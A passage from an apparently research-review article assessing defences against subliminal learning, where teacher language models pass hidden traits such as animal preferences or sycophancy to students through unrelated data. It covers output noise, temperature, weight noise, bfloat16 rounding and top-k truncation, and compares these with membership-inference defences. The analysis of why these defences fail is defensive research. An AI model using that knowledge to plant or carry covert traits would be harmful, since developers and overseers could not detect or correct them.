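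The same formula applies to useful knowledge. A useful difference of 0.5 between two logits reaches a ratio of 2 after 16 readings. Noise therefore hides small differences for longer than large ones, which is the best argument for using it. After 1,000 readings at s = 1, a student could have learned the large useful differences while the trait's ratio was still only 0.63. But this protection would disappear as the number of readings grew, and until then the student would also miss any useful differences as small as the trait.

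Research on ordinary distillation is consistent with this. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) models errors in a teacher's probabilities as zero-mean noise, which adds noise to the student's gradients. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that the variance between independently trained students grows linearly with the noise in the teacher's outputs, in both linear regression and neural networks. If the same holds for traits, noise would make some students inherit more of a trait and others less, but would change the average little.

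### When noisy logits become probabilities

Most distillation trains on probabilities instead of logits, and the noise then no longer cancels exactly. Because softmax is nonlinear, the average of many noisy probabilities differs from the noise-free probability.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, 906 and one alternative. The neutral teacher's logit for 906 is 3 below the alternative's, which gives 906 a probability of 4.7%. The owl teacher's logit for 906 is only 2.3 below, which gives it 9.1%. Adding independent noise of s = 1 to both logits raises the average probabilities to about 9.1% and 15.1%. More data won't remove this distortion, so the student will learn probabilities that are too even.

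But the noise distorts both teachers in the same way, so it does not remove the difference between them. In this case, the gap in probability widens from 4.4 to 6.0 percentage points. Converted back to logits, the gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.57, so about four-fifths of the trait's effect remains, however much averaging is done. Useful differences between logits shrink in much the same way.

Replacing tokens at random also dilutes the trait without removing it. If a provider replaces half of the numbers with uniform random ones, the other half still come from the owl teacher. In the five-token example, someone counting how often 906 appears would need about 170 draws to tell the owl teacher from the neutral one at a ratio of 2. Replacing half of the draws with random numbers below 1,000 raises this to about 350. In real text, the random tokens would also corrupt the context for the tokens that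 follow, which might weaken the trait further, but they would ruin a mathematical proof or a computer program. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that deliberately kept the teacher's number frequencies, so their result does not test this defence.

### Sampling temperature

Ordinary sampling is a kind of output noise. Drawing a token at temperature T is equivalent to adding independent noise from the skewed Gumbel distribution, scaled by T, to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. At T = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28. Hadley and Gultepe sampled their number lists at T = 1 without truncating the probabilities, and their Llama students still named the teacher's favourite animal almost every time. Traits therefore transfer despite a fair amount of noise.

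Raising the temperature adds more noise. The table shows the five-token example at four temperatures. The last column gives the number of draws needed for the difference in how often 906 appears to reach twice its standard error.

| Temperature | 412, neutral teacher | 906, neutral teacher | 906, owl teacher | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 170 |
| 2 | 36% | 8.1% | 11.1% | 330 |
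| 5 | 26% | 14.4% | 16.3% | 1,500 |
| 10 | 23% | 17.1% | 18.1% | 5,500 |

At T = 10 the five numbers are almost equally likely, and a teacher writing code at that temperature would produce gibberish. Even so, 5,500 draws is a small dataset. If the provider releases probabilities instead of sampled tokens, a higher temperature adds no noise, and the student's developer can recover the original ratios by applying the same temperature to the student.

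Nief and colleagues appear to have run the only direct test of how temperature affects subliminal learning. They generated number lists at different temperatures and trained students on them at several LoRA ranks. The results varied by animal. A preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while a preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature could therefore increase the transfer of some traits.

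Nief and colleagues suggest that the effect of sampling temperature depends on how confident the teacher is at the divergence tokens. If the teacher strongly favours one number that reflects its trait, always choosing the most likely token puts that number in the data every time. If it divides its probability among several such numbers, a higher temperature lets more of them into the data. They also expect an extreme temperature to erase the signal, since the output would be almost uniformly random. They did not measure useful learning.

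Transfer also varied far more with the random seed used to generate the data than with the seed used for training, so sampling noise had not fully averaged out even with 10,000 lists. Anyone testing a noise defence on a single dataset could easily credit the defence for weak transfer that was due to chance.

No published experiment seems to have added noise directly to a teacher's logits and measured both the trait and task accuracy at each noise level. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) says more broadly that little is known about how to mitigate subliminal learning or how mitigation affects useful learning. The case against logit noise therefore depends on the averaging argument and on the fact that traits survive sampling. The averaging argument would be easy to test. If it is correct, about the same amount of the trait should transfer when a provider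 doubles the noise and the student gets four times as much data.

### Noise that repeats

If a provider adds fresh noise to every answer, a customer can average it out by sending the same prompt many times. Making the noise depend only on the prompt prevents this, but the customer can still average over different prompts, and a trait that affects all the answers will remain. The n in the formula then counts distinct prompts instead of queries. This hardly limits a customer who requests number lists, since Nief and colleagues estimate that their template allows about 640,000 different prompts.

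This kind of noise need not harm the student's useful learning. *Deep Model Compression* (2016) added noise to a teacher's logits and kept each example's noise fixed throughout training. The students did better than those trained on clean logits. The paper's explanation is that a noisy teacher acts like several similar teachers with small variations. The paper did not measure hidden traits, but if a student can learn the task better from noisy logits, it can probably learn a consistent trait from them too.

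Fixed noise matters more when there is little data. Training for several passes over the same noisy answers gives the student no new noisy samples to average, and it may memorize the errors.

A provider could go further and add the same random offset to a token's logit in every context. This would never average out, but it wouldn't cancel the trait either, unless the offset happened to point the other way. The student would learn the trait and the offset together. (Choosing the distortion deliberately, so that it harms a copier, is anti-distillation.)

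Brockers and colleagues tested a fixed distortion in the digit classifier. Before training, they added Gaussian noise once to the student's output weights, either in the layer that produces the meaningless outputs or in the layer that produces the digits. Noise in the first of these layers skews every update in the same way, so a larger batch doesn't help. They derived how well the student's first updates should line up with the teacher's displacement:

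$$\cos_{\text{noisy}} = \frac{\cos_{\text{clean}}}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

Here r is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the layer's own weights. At r = 1, 71% of the alignment remains. At r = 3, 32% remains, although the derivation assumes small noise and gives only an upper bound. In the experiments, the first hidden layer's alignment followed the curve well, while the second layer's fell faster.

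Transfer fell as the noise grew, whichever layer the researchers perturbed. Training partly removed the noise from the layer for the meaningless outputs by moving that layer back toward the teacher's. The digit layer received no training, so its noise remained. When the researchers froze the noisy layer for the meaningless outputs, using more training images or more outputs restored only part of the lost transfer.

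This is better evidence of protection than any for independent noise, but the method would be hard to use. A language model has a single output layer, which produces the trait and everything else. Noise large enough to block the trait would presumably also damage the student's other answers, and training on useful text might restore both the answers and the trait. The digit experiment can't show whether this would happen, because reading digits was the trait and the student had no other skill to lose.

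### Noise on the weights

Hadley and Gultepe added noise to a model's weights and found that transfer became stronger. For each weight matrix W they computed

$$W \leftarrow W + \sigma\,\mathrm{std}(W)\,\varepsilon$$

where std(W) is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries and ε is fresh Gaussian noise for each entry. They used σ = 0.10 for Gemma 2B and σ = 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest noise at which each model could still follow instructions. In Gemma the noise covered the embedding, attention and feed-forward layers, but in Llama they had to leave the attention weights alone. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, with 30,000 number lists for each teacher.

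With noise, students' preferences for the teacher's animal rose 1.9 times as much as they did without it in Gemma, and 1.3 times as much in Llama. The conference abstract by Hadley and Gultepe gives larger factors, 2.7 and 1.8, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The noise alone barely changed which animals the models preferred before training.

They designed the experiment to find out what kind of link connects owls to numbers. If the link is based on meaning, as when cats lead to more nines because they are said to have nine lives, random noise should weaken it. If the link comes from accidental structure in the weights, more noise should create more of that structure. The result favours the accidental explanation, though they caution that it isn't proof.

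The experiment has a large gap as a test of a defence because Hadley and Gultepe did not give the teacher and student different noise, which is what would happen if a provider added noise only to its own model. They built both models from the same noisy copy, so the two still shared their starting weights and the shared-initialization theorem still applies.

The theorem suggests that if the trait shifts the teacher's weights by D and the noise shifts them by a further E, a student that starts from the clean weights gets a first update of about F(D + E). This update still includes the part due to the trait, FD. It also includes FE, which makes the student imitate the damage from the noise. FE doesn't average out, because E is a single draw that affects all of the data. It is unclear whether FE would overwhelm the trait, and the approximation may fail at σ = 0.10. The provider could add little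 more noise anyway, since Gemma was already near the point where it stopped following instructions. Adding noise and then training the model to repair the damage is a separate method.

### Numerical precision

Computers store weights with a limited number of digits. The bfloat16 format, common in AI training, takes half the memory of the standard 32-bit format but is much coarser. Near 0.1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0005 apart, so if training tries to change a weight of 0.1 by 0.0001, the result rounds back to 0.1. This can happen at every step, so a long series of small changes in the same direction may add up to nothing. Rounding could therefore stop a weak but consistent signal that would survive random noise.

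Madl reran the entanglement experiment at different precisions and found a large effect of this kind. The table shows the probability that the student says the trait word after training.

| Training recipe | Pythia-410M | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Mixed precision: bfloat16 calculations, 32-bit stored weights | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Mixed precision: float16 calculations, 32-bit stored weights | 0.49 | 0.77 |
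| bfloat16 stored weights, 32-bit optimizer | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| bfloat16 throughout | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Standard mixed precision gave no protection, because it keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in which small changes can accumulate. Transfer fell only when the weights themselves were stored in bfloat16, and it fell most when the optimizer used bfloat16 too. The low precision interfered with learning the trait rather than merely hiding it. A Pythia student trained in 32-bit showed the trait just as strongly when Madl tested it in bfloat16, and one trained in bfloat16 did not show it when tested in 32-bit.

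These are single comparisons, one for each model family, and a probability of 0.16 in Qwen is still high for a word that the student never trained on directly. The protection also depends on the trait. Sycophancy, which travels through the model's inner layers, transferred almost as well in bfloat16. Changing the format moved the sycophantic student's score on Madl's measure of agreement with false claims by 0.8 points, but moved the scores of four students without the trait by 2.3 to 3.7 points. So bfloat16 storage can change a student's behaviour in other ways while leaving an inherited trait in place. The leakage figures also don't measure how much useful learning the rounding prevented, and there is no obvious reason why rounding would preserve small useful changes.

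Two studies, one by Hadley and Gultepe and one by Nief and colleagues, also trained students in bfloat16, and animal preferences still transferred. This may be because their software settings led to mixed-precision training. LoRA could also explain it, since part of the add-on normally starts at zero, where bfloat16 values are very close together and small changes are less likely to disappear. Madl instead trained all of the students' weights. Developers who fine-tune with LoRA, as many do, should therefore not count on bfloat16 to prevent a trait from transferring.

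## Cutting outputs down to the top tokens or a single token

Truncation removes small token probabilities rather than obscuring them with noise. A provider can truncate during generation, by never sampling unlikely tokens from the teacher, or when releasing probabilities, by reporting only the largest. A developer who has the full probabilities can also truncate them while training the student.

| Method | What remains at each position |
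|---|---|
| Top-k | The k likeliest tokens |
| Nucleus sampling (top-p) | The smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p |
| Threshold sampling | Every token with a probability above t |
| Greedy decoding | The single likeliest token |
| Sampled token only | One token drawn from the full probabilities, without the probabilities themselves |

Truncation could remove hidden signals if they sit in the tail, the many tokens that each have a very small probability. Zur and colleagues argue that numbers entangled with an animal, such as 087 with "owl", are usually improbable. In ordinary use they appear too rarely to matter, but the student can learn a preference for the animal from a slight excess of them across tens of thousands of sampled numbers. If so, a provider could delete the tail with little effect on ordinary answers.

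### Where the cut falls

The five-token example from earlier shows when this works. The owl teacher differs from the neutral one only in giving 906 a higher logit. The table shows how often each teacher would write 906 after each kind of cut, with the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 100%.

| Cut | Neutral teacher writes 906 | Owl teacher writes 906 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 5.0% |
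| Top 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Top 4 | 0% | 5.2% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0% | 5.2% |
| Threshold, t = 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| Threshold, t = 0.03 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |

In this example, a deep cut removes the trait completely, but a shallower one makes it easier to detect. When only the top four tokens are kept, the neutral teacher has 781 in fourth place and never writes 906. The owl teacher has 906 in fourth place instead and writes it about once every 19 draws. A single 906 is therefore enough to tell the teachers apart, whereas without a cut, someone counting 906s needs about 170 draws.

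A real trait shifts many logits at many positions, so the same truncation rule will delete the signal at some positions and strengthen it at others. Experiments would have to show which effect is larger.

### Threshold sampling

Zur and colleagues tested whether low-probability tokens transfer the owl preference in GPT-4.1 nano. When the teacher could write only tokens with a probability above 5%, the success rate of transfer fell from 60% to about 28%. This threshold is strict, because at most 19 tokens can exceed it at any step. After also trying nucleus sampling, they concluded that improbable tokens contribute to transfer but don't fully explain it, either because some entangled tokens are more probable than expected or because other mechanisms are involved.

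The result is the best direct evidence for the tail idea, but calculating what fraction of the trait remained would require a control student that went through the same cut. The fraction would be a third if that control scored 12%, as the control in the original owl experiment did, and nearly half if it scored zero. The test also covered only one animal and did not measure useful learning.

### One token per position

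Greedy decoding discards every token except the most likely one at each step, but preferences still transferred through greedily decoded number lists in experiments by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues and by Nief, Fu and colleagues.

Hidden traits can still get through at divergence tokens, where the top two candidates are nearly tied. Suppose a neutral teacher gives the token 412 a logit of 3.0 and 906 a logit of 2.6, and a preference for owls adds 0.7 to the logit for 906. If these are the only two options, the neutral teacher writes 906 in 40% of draws under ordinary sampling, and the owl-preferring teacher does so in 57%. Under greedy decoding, the neutral teacher never writes 906 and the owl-preferring teacher always does, so keeping only the top token widens the gap between them.

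Madl compared soft labels (the teacher's full probabilities) with greedy labels (only its most likely token) in the earlier Pythia-410M setup, with random text and the trait word left out of the loss. Averaged over six trait words, the student's probability of the trait word reached 0.55 with soft labels and 0.51 with greedy labels, so greedy labels left about 93% of the trait in place.

Releasing one sampled token made even less difference. In a separate comparison, Madl measured transfer of 0.54 with one sampled token per position and 0.52 with full soft labels, a difference within the variation between runs. This fits the earlier argument about average gradients. Replacing the random text with coherent text cut transfer by more than half, to 0.23, and also sampling a single token lowered it only to 0.22.

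Truncation might work better with other teachers than it did with these. On random text, the trait word dominated the teacher's output. With that word left out, its neighbours in the unembedding, such as "eight" for "seven", were probably often the most likely tokens left, so removing the least likely tokens would not remove them. A faint preference might show up in less likely tokens, which truncation would remove. But when Madl used number sequences and a favourite digit as the trait, greedy labels did not weaken the small effect. The digit's probability reached 0.017 both with greedy labels and with text sampled from the teacher. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, it reached 0.018 with greedy labels and 0.011 with sampled text.

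Madl also writes that top-k and nucleus truncation cannot remove this kind of trait. This is an inference from where the signal is located, since the study did not test either method. Its distillation variants used greedy labels, different numbers of sampled tokens, and coherent text. The greedy result supports the inference because greedy decoding is the most extreme truncation, keeping only the most likely token. It does not show what happens when a student trains on the probabilities of, say, the top ten tokens.

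### Distilling from the top k probabilities

Tang and colleagues did run that experiment. Let t_v be the teacher's probability for token v, p_v the student's, and S_k the teacher's k likeliest tokens at a given position. The plain top-k loss is

$$\ell_k = \sum_{v \in S_k} t_v\,(\log t_v - \log p_v)$$

averaged over all positions. If k covers the whole vocabulary, this is the forward KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If k is 1, it amounts to hard-label training on the teacher's likeliest token, weighted by how probable the teacher considers that token.

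The loss ignores the teacher's probabilities outside the top k, but it still changes the student's. Writing m for the total teacher probability of the kept tokens, the gradient on the student's logit for token i is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} m\,p_i - t_i & \text{if } i \text{ is among the top } k \\ m\,p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it always lowers a discarded token's logit. It raises a kept token's logit until the student's probability reaches t_i/m, which is higher than the teacher's own. In the five-token example, the cut leaves the trait's signal intact and adds a large error on the discarded token. A student that starts out identical to the neutral teacher and trains on the owl teacher's top four tokens gets a gradient of −0.0255 on 906, compared with −0.0245 from the full probabilities. The gradient on the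 discarded 781 rises from 0.001 to 0.040.

In the main experiment, both models were Pythia-160M. The teacher had trained on synthetic documents that treated the bear as everyone's favourite animal, which raised the teacher's probability of naming the bear on test prompts from 0.001 to 0.276. The student continued passages of ordinary text, and the researchers screened out any that mentioned bears or associated words. They tried values of k from 1 to the full 50,304 tokens. For each value, they also trained control students in the same way on a teacher whose documents did not mention animals.

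Transfer was positive at every k that could be evaluated, and it peaked at a k of 5 to 30. Keeping fewer tokens could therefore transfer more of the preference than keeping all of them. In the two pairs of models tested, transfer peaked at the same k and was about as strong when students trained on the original continuations of the passages instead of text they had written themselves. The effect also appeared for other animals, and for favourite trees and colours.

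At k = 1, the students' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to more than five times that of the untrained student, so Tang and colleagues excluded these students. With only one token kept, t_i/m is exactly 1, so the loss trains the student to give all its probability to a single token, which makes it very bad at predicting ordinary text. The missing k = 1 result for this pair is not evidence that keeping a single token protects against trait transfer.

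Most of the signal came from animal names. Words related to bears appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model. The earlier result that removing 43 animal-name tokens sharply reduced transfer but did not end it comes from this experiment at k = 10. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M after the removal. It is unclear what carried the remaining transfer. Most of the other changes in the teacher's top ten involved tokens unrelated to animals, but some animal-related words may not have been removed.

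Tang and colleagues don't establish why truncation strengthens transfer, but the gradient may explain it. Suppose the ten likeliest tokens hold 60% of the teacher's probability and "bear" is among them with 3%. After rescaling, the student's target for "bear" is 5%. At positions where "bear" is dropped, training lowers the student's probability for it only in proportion to that probability, which is already tiny. The increases are therefore larger than the decreases. This would also explain why transfer peaks at an intermediate k, since "bear" is seldom kept when k is very small and there is almost no rescaling when k is very large. At k = 1,000, with Pythia-160M teaching Pythia-410M, "bear" was kept at 28% of positions, and the kept tokens held 98% of the teacher's probability.

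This experiment is less informative about number lists, because a provider that releases only text would not reveal the teacher's probabilities for animal names. But it is realistic for a company distilling its own models, and such a company may truncate outputs for reasons unrelated to safety.

### What the cut costs

Sampling only from the top tokens does little harm to generated text. Tang and colleagues generated their synthetic documents with k = 20 and p = 0.8, which are ordinary settings for fluent writing. Greedy decoding reduces variety more, because it always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

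Truncating the probabilities a student learns from is much more damaging. Developers do it anyway because the full probabilities take up so much storage. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that Llama 3's probabilities for a trillion tokens would fill 128 petabytes. They trained students with 300 million parameters on a teacher ten times larger, using the plain top-k loss. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

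| Tokens kept | Calibration error | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Share of the gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 1.2% | 2.81 | 0% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 3.04 | −395% |
| 12 | 4.7% | 2.87 | −99% |
| 25 | 3.2% | 2.82 | −21% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 2.80 | 5% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 2.77 | 55% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 2.76 | 77% |
| All | 0.7% | 2.75 | 100% |

With 25 tokens or fewer, the student predicted text worse than one trained without a teacher. The rescaling described above causes this by making the student overconfident in the top tokens. The student also learns nothing about rare words, because plain top-k training discards the correct next word when the teacher gives it a low probability.

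The bear preference thus transferred best at a k of 5 to 30, almost entirely within the range where plain top-k distillation gave a worse prediction loss than no distillation. The two experiments used different models and training setups, so the comparison is rough. Prediction loss may also exaggerate the damage. When Anshumann and colleagues trained a student with 3 billion parameters on a Llama 3 teacher, keeping 12 tokens again made the loss worse than no distillation, but the average score on a set of tests rose from 55.6 to 56.6. Using the full probabilities raised the score to 57.5, so the truncated student kept about half of the gain.

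Another version of top-k distillation fails in the opposite way. It rescales both models' top-k probabilities to add up to one before comparing them, so the loss doesn't measure how much probability the student gives to all other tokens. Huang and Wei (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* that the student can then drift toward tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. They kept 16 tokens and tested this version on MATH500, a set of maths problems. They compared it with a method that used the teacher's probability only for the token the student had written, and with their own correction.

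| Student and teacher | Rescaled top 16 | Written token only | Top 16 with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OpenThinker3-7B | 68.8% | 74.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 31.3% | 43.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 81.8% | 83.0% | 83.5% |

The student that saw one probability per position did better in every case than the student that saw sixteen. The damage ranged from under two points for the last pair to nearly twenty for the Llama student, and it extended beyond mathematics. On a science test, the first student scored 23% with the rescaled top 16 and 76% with the correction.

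### Corrections that make truncation cheap

The correction adds one artificial token that stands for everything outside the top k. Its target value is the total probability the teacher gives to the discarded tokens, and the student must match that total. Anshumann and colleagues had tried a similar "ghost token" in ordinary distillation. With 50 tokens kept, it raised the share of the gain from 5% to 59%. Huang and Wei found that k hardly matters with their version. Averaged over six maths tests, a small Qwen student scored 30.4% with two tokens kept and 30.9% with 32.

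This makes a very deep cut practical, and it might work for a trait that is in the tail. In the five-token example, if we keep the top two tokens plus an artificial one, the student receives only a combined probability for the other three numbers, which is 20.2% from the owl teacher and 18.1% from the neutral teacher. It doesn't learn that the increase belongs to 906. If it divides the increase among the three in proportion to its existing probabilities, 906 rises from 2.5% to only 2.8%, instead of 5.0%, so about an eighth of the trait's effect on 906 gets through.

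An artificial token would do nothing about a trait that changes the top tokens, and the greedy results suggest that many traits do. In ordinary distillation, it gives the kept tokens exactly the same gradient as the full probabilities would. It would therefore remove the extra push that plain top-k gives to a word like "bear", but not the push from the teacher's own preference.

As a correction, Anshumann and colleagues then drew about 12 tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities, instead of keeping the 12 most likely. The student's loss matched that of full distillation, and its gradient pointed within 4 degrees of the full gradient, compared with 58 degrees for the top 12. The method works because it reproduces the full gradient on average, including any part that carries a trait, so it probably offers no protection against trait transfer.

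No published experiment seems to have measured trait transfer with either correction. Repeating the bear experiment with an artificial tail token and a k of 2 would be the fairest test of the tail idea, because the students should learn nearly as well as undefended ones. If the preference still transferred, neither a lost tail nor poor training could explain the result.

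## The same defences against membership inference

Privacy researchers were adding noise to model outputs and truncating them years before anyone described subliminal learning. They wanted to prevent membership inference, working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why membership alone can be sensitive with a model trained on the records of patients with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that the person probably has the disease.

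As with traits, researchers hoped that blurring or hiding a model's confidences would help protect information the owner wants to keep private. But membership inference has been studied for longer, and other researchers have tried hard to break each proposed defence.

### Masking the confidence scores

A classifier is usually more confident about records it trained on. If it gives the correct label a probability of 99% for one hospital record and 60% for a similar one, the first record is more likely to have been in the training data.

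Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, tried to hide this difference with carefully chosen noise. The provider trains its own classifier to guess membership from the confidence scores. For each answer, the provider looks for the smallest change to the scores that makes this classifier rate membership and non-membership as equally likely. The change must not alter which label has the highest score, and the provider also limits the average distortion. MemGuard adds the change only some of the time, but makes the same choice whenever a query is repeated, so an attacker learns nothing new by asking again.

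Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on a classifier trained on records of places people had visited. Without the defence, the best attack guessed membership correctly 81.1% of the time, where 50% is chance. With enough noise, the accuracy of every attack they tried fell to about 50%, and the classifier's predicted labels were exactly as accurate as before.

*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* repeated the test in 2020 with an observer who knew how the defence worked. Four of the six original attacks did not account for the defence. In the new test, attack accuracy was 69.1% on the defended location classifier, where Jia and colleagues had reported 50.1%, and 74.2% instead of 50.3% on a defended classifier of Texas hospital records. The best attacks on the undefended models reached 81.1% and 79.4% respectively, so about 61% and 82% of the advantage over random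 guessing remained.

### Attacks that use only labels

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "confidence masking" for defences that obscure a model's scores but leave its predicted labels mostly unchanged. They objected that an observer can still infer just as much from labels that don't change.

The crudest label-only method guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly. If half of the candidate records are members, its accuracy is

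$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

where the two a's are the model's accuracy on training records and on new ones. The Texas classifier above labelled 99.95% of its training records correctly but only 51.8% of new ones, which gives 74.1%. That is almost exactly the accuracy of the best attack on the defended model, so MemGuard had hidden little beyond what the labels revealed anyway.

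Choquette-Choo and colleagues improved on this by checking how easily the model's predicted label changes when the record is changed slightly. The labels of training records tend to change less easily, so stability can stand in for the hidden confidence score. The table shows how often each kind of attack guessed membership correctly.

| Dataset | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Labels only, no defence | Labels only, MemGuard |
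|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Purchases | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census data) | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

These results come from small, older classifiers, each trained on at most 10,000 records, and most of them overfitted badly. The results can't be used to predict how much a current language model would leak. However, the last two columns match by design, and they would match for any model whose labels the defence doesn't change.

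Choquette-Choo and colleagues also classed top-k truncation and rounding of the scores as confidence masking. They expected both to fail against label-only attacks but reported no test of either. Madl's result with greedy labels fits that expectation, since the top answer alone carried most of a trait. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' tests, only differential privacy and a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced membership leakage. Both change the training itself, and both made the model less accurate.

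### Distillation as a privacy barrier

Another approach is to withhold the teacher model, which trained on private records, and release only a student that never saw them. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested how much privacy this provides. Everything the student learns about the private records comes through the teacher, so attacks on the student can't be stronger than the best attacks on the teacher, but they aren't guaranteed to be much weaker.

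In one test, teachers were trained on 30,000 small images and students on the teachers' soft labels for 14,725 other images, with near-duplicates removed. Membership became harder to infer on average, but some records gained little protection. For 5% of the private images, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. For 5% of the purchase and hospital records, it fell by less than 5 and 4 points, respectively.

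The researchers could even infer membership without querying a model on the record in question. For one private image, of a red parrot, they could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on it, using only predictions on ten other images from the student's training set. Only two of the ten showed birds. The other eight had similar red colours, and a teacher trained on the parrot scored them as slightly more bird-like.

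This is close to subliminal learning, since information about a parrot passed through pictures of other things. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) links the two subjects, citing work by Behrens and Zdeborová in which distillation transmitted information about memorized examples that the student had never seen. Jagielski and colleagues also found that attacks on the finished student worked better than attacks using only the teacher's answers to the student's queries, even though those answers were the student's only source of information about the private images. Training on the answers seems to have made the hidden information easier to extract.

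Flattening the teacher's probabilities with a higher distillation temperature did not help. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 4 to 0.1, the attack identified about a quarter as many members at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, while the students' accuracy stayed similar. This is consistent with the small probabilities carrying information about membership.

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, extended the question to language models. They fine-tuned teachers on 5,500 instruction records and used six methods to distil them on 5,500 others. They measured leakage by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is guesswork. The best attacks on the teachers scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Leakage from the students ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 depending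 on the distillation method, so all six methods reduced leakage without eliminating it.

Smaller students leaked less. Among students of a GPT-2 teacher, the average AUC fell from 0.610 for the largest to 0.576 for the smallest, but performance relative to the teacher also fell, from 86% to 78%, so some of the apparent protection may come from poorer learning. Training on more text written by the student itself increased leakage, raising the AUC of one attack from 0.69 to 0.76.

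### Leakage from on-policy distillation

Lu, Patterson and colleagues (*Leaky Students*, 2026) studied a version of on-policy distillation in which the student writes the answers and sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a confidential reference answer, such as a doctor's notes on a case. They trained five base models on each of three subjects (mathematics, medicine and programming), which gave 15 students. For each student, they took 1,024 records, half of which the teacher had used, and tried to identify which ones those were.

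The obvious test, measuring how well the student predicted a record's reference answer, barely distinguished training records from others, with an AUC of 0.516 for one mathematics student. Lu and colleagues then had the students write new answers and compared the token probabilities with those of similar models trained without the candidate records. This gave an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing method on each student. Most of the improvement came from using the students' own answers, since existing methods reached 0.826 on the same text.

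The signal was sparse in the mathematics experiment, where only about 7% of tokens were more probable under the student than under every comparison model. About 83% of the tokens with the largest excess came from answers to member records. Hiding the token probabilities weakened the attack but did not stop it. With only text available, the AUC ranged from 0.660 to 0.854 across the 15 students. These figures apply to an observer who has the candidate's reference answer, the original base model, the teacher and details of the training.

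Lu and colleagues also changed how they trained one of the students, Qwen3-1.7B. The gains below are percentage points over the base model on a standard test in each subject.

| Training method | Maths: gain | Maths: AUC | Medicine: gain | Medicine: AUC | Code: gain | Code: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 5.00 | 0.92 | 3.98 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 2.50 | 0.65 | 2.46 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
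| LoRA with differential privacy | 1.67 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

Differential privacy reduced the membership inference attack to chance, but the medical student model had learned almost nothing with this defence, so it had little to leak. The result looks better in mathematics, where a third of the gain survived, but that third is 1.67 points, or only four more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts at each).

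### One record or a whole distribution

Membership inference attacks try to detect whether a model was trained on a particular record. A trait can affect a large share of what the teacher writes, so some privacy defences are much less promising against trait transfer. MemGuard, for instance, adds the same noise each time a record is queried, which protects against repeated queries about that record, but a student is exposed to the trait again with each new prompt. There is also no reason to expect noise chosen to disrupt membership inference to cancel a trait such as a preference for owls.

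Reducing overfitting may also fail to prevent trait transfer. It hinders membership inference by making a model's outputs on training records more like its outputs on new ones, but a teacher model can have a preference for owls without having memorized anything. LoRA reduced membership leakage in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but it seems to make subliminal learning easier.

Distribution inference is a closer comparison. It aims to discover a property of the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) distinguishes properties aggregated over all records from properties of individual records. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) argues that differential privacy doesn't prevent distribution inference, because it obscures only what each record contributes,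 and cites earlier experiments in which differential privacy failed to prevent it.

*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) tested several defences that add noise during training and found them unlikely to work. Resampling the data could work only if the trainer knew which property to hide. A developer worried about inherited traits usually doesn't know this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes the main threat as a trait that nobody has specified or tested for.

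The comparison with distribution inference is also limited, because an observer tries to extract a fact from a finished model, while a student picks up a trait as a by-product of imitation. Differential privacy's failure to hide a dataset's properties is therefore a reason to doubt that it will stop trait transfer, but it isn't direct evidence that it won't.

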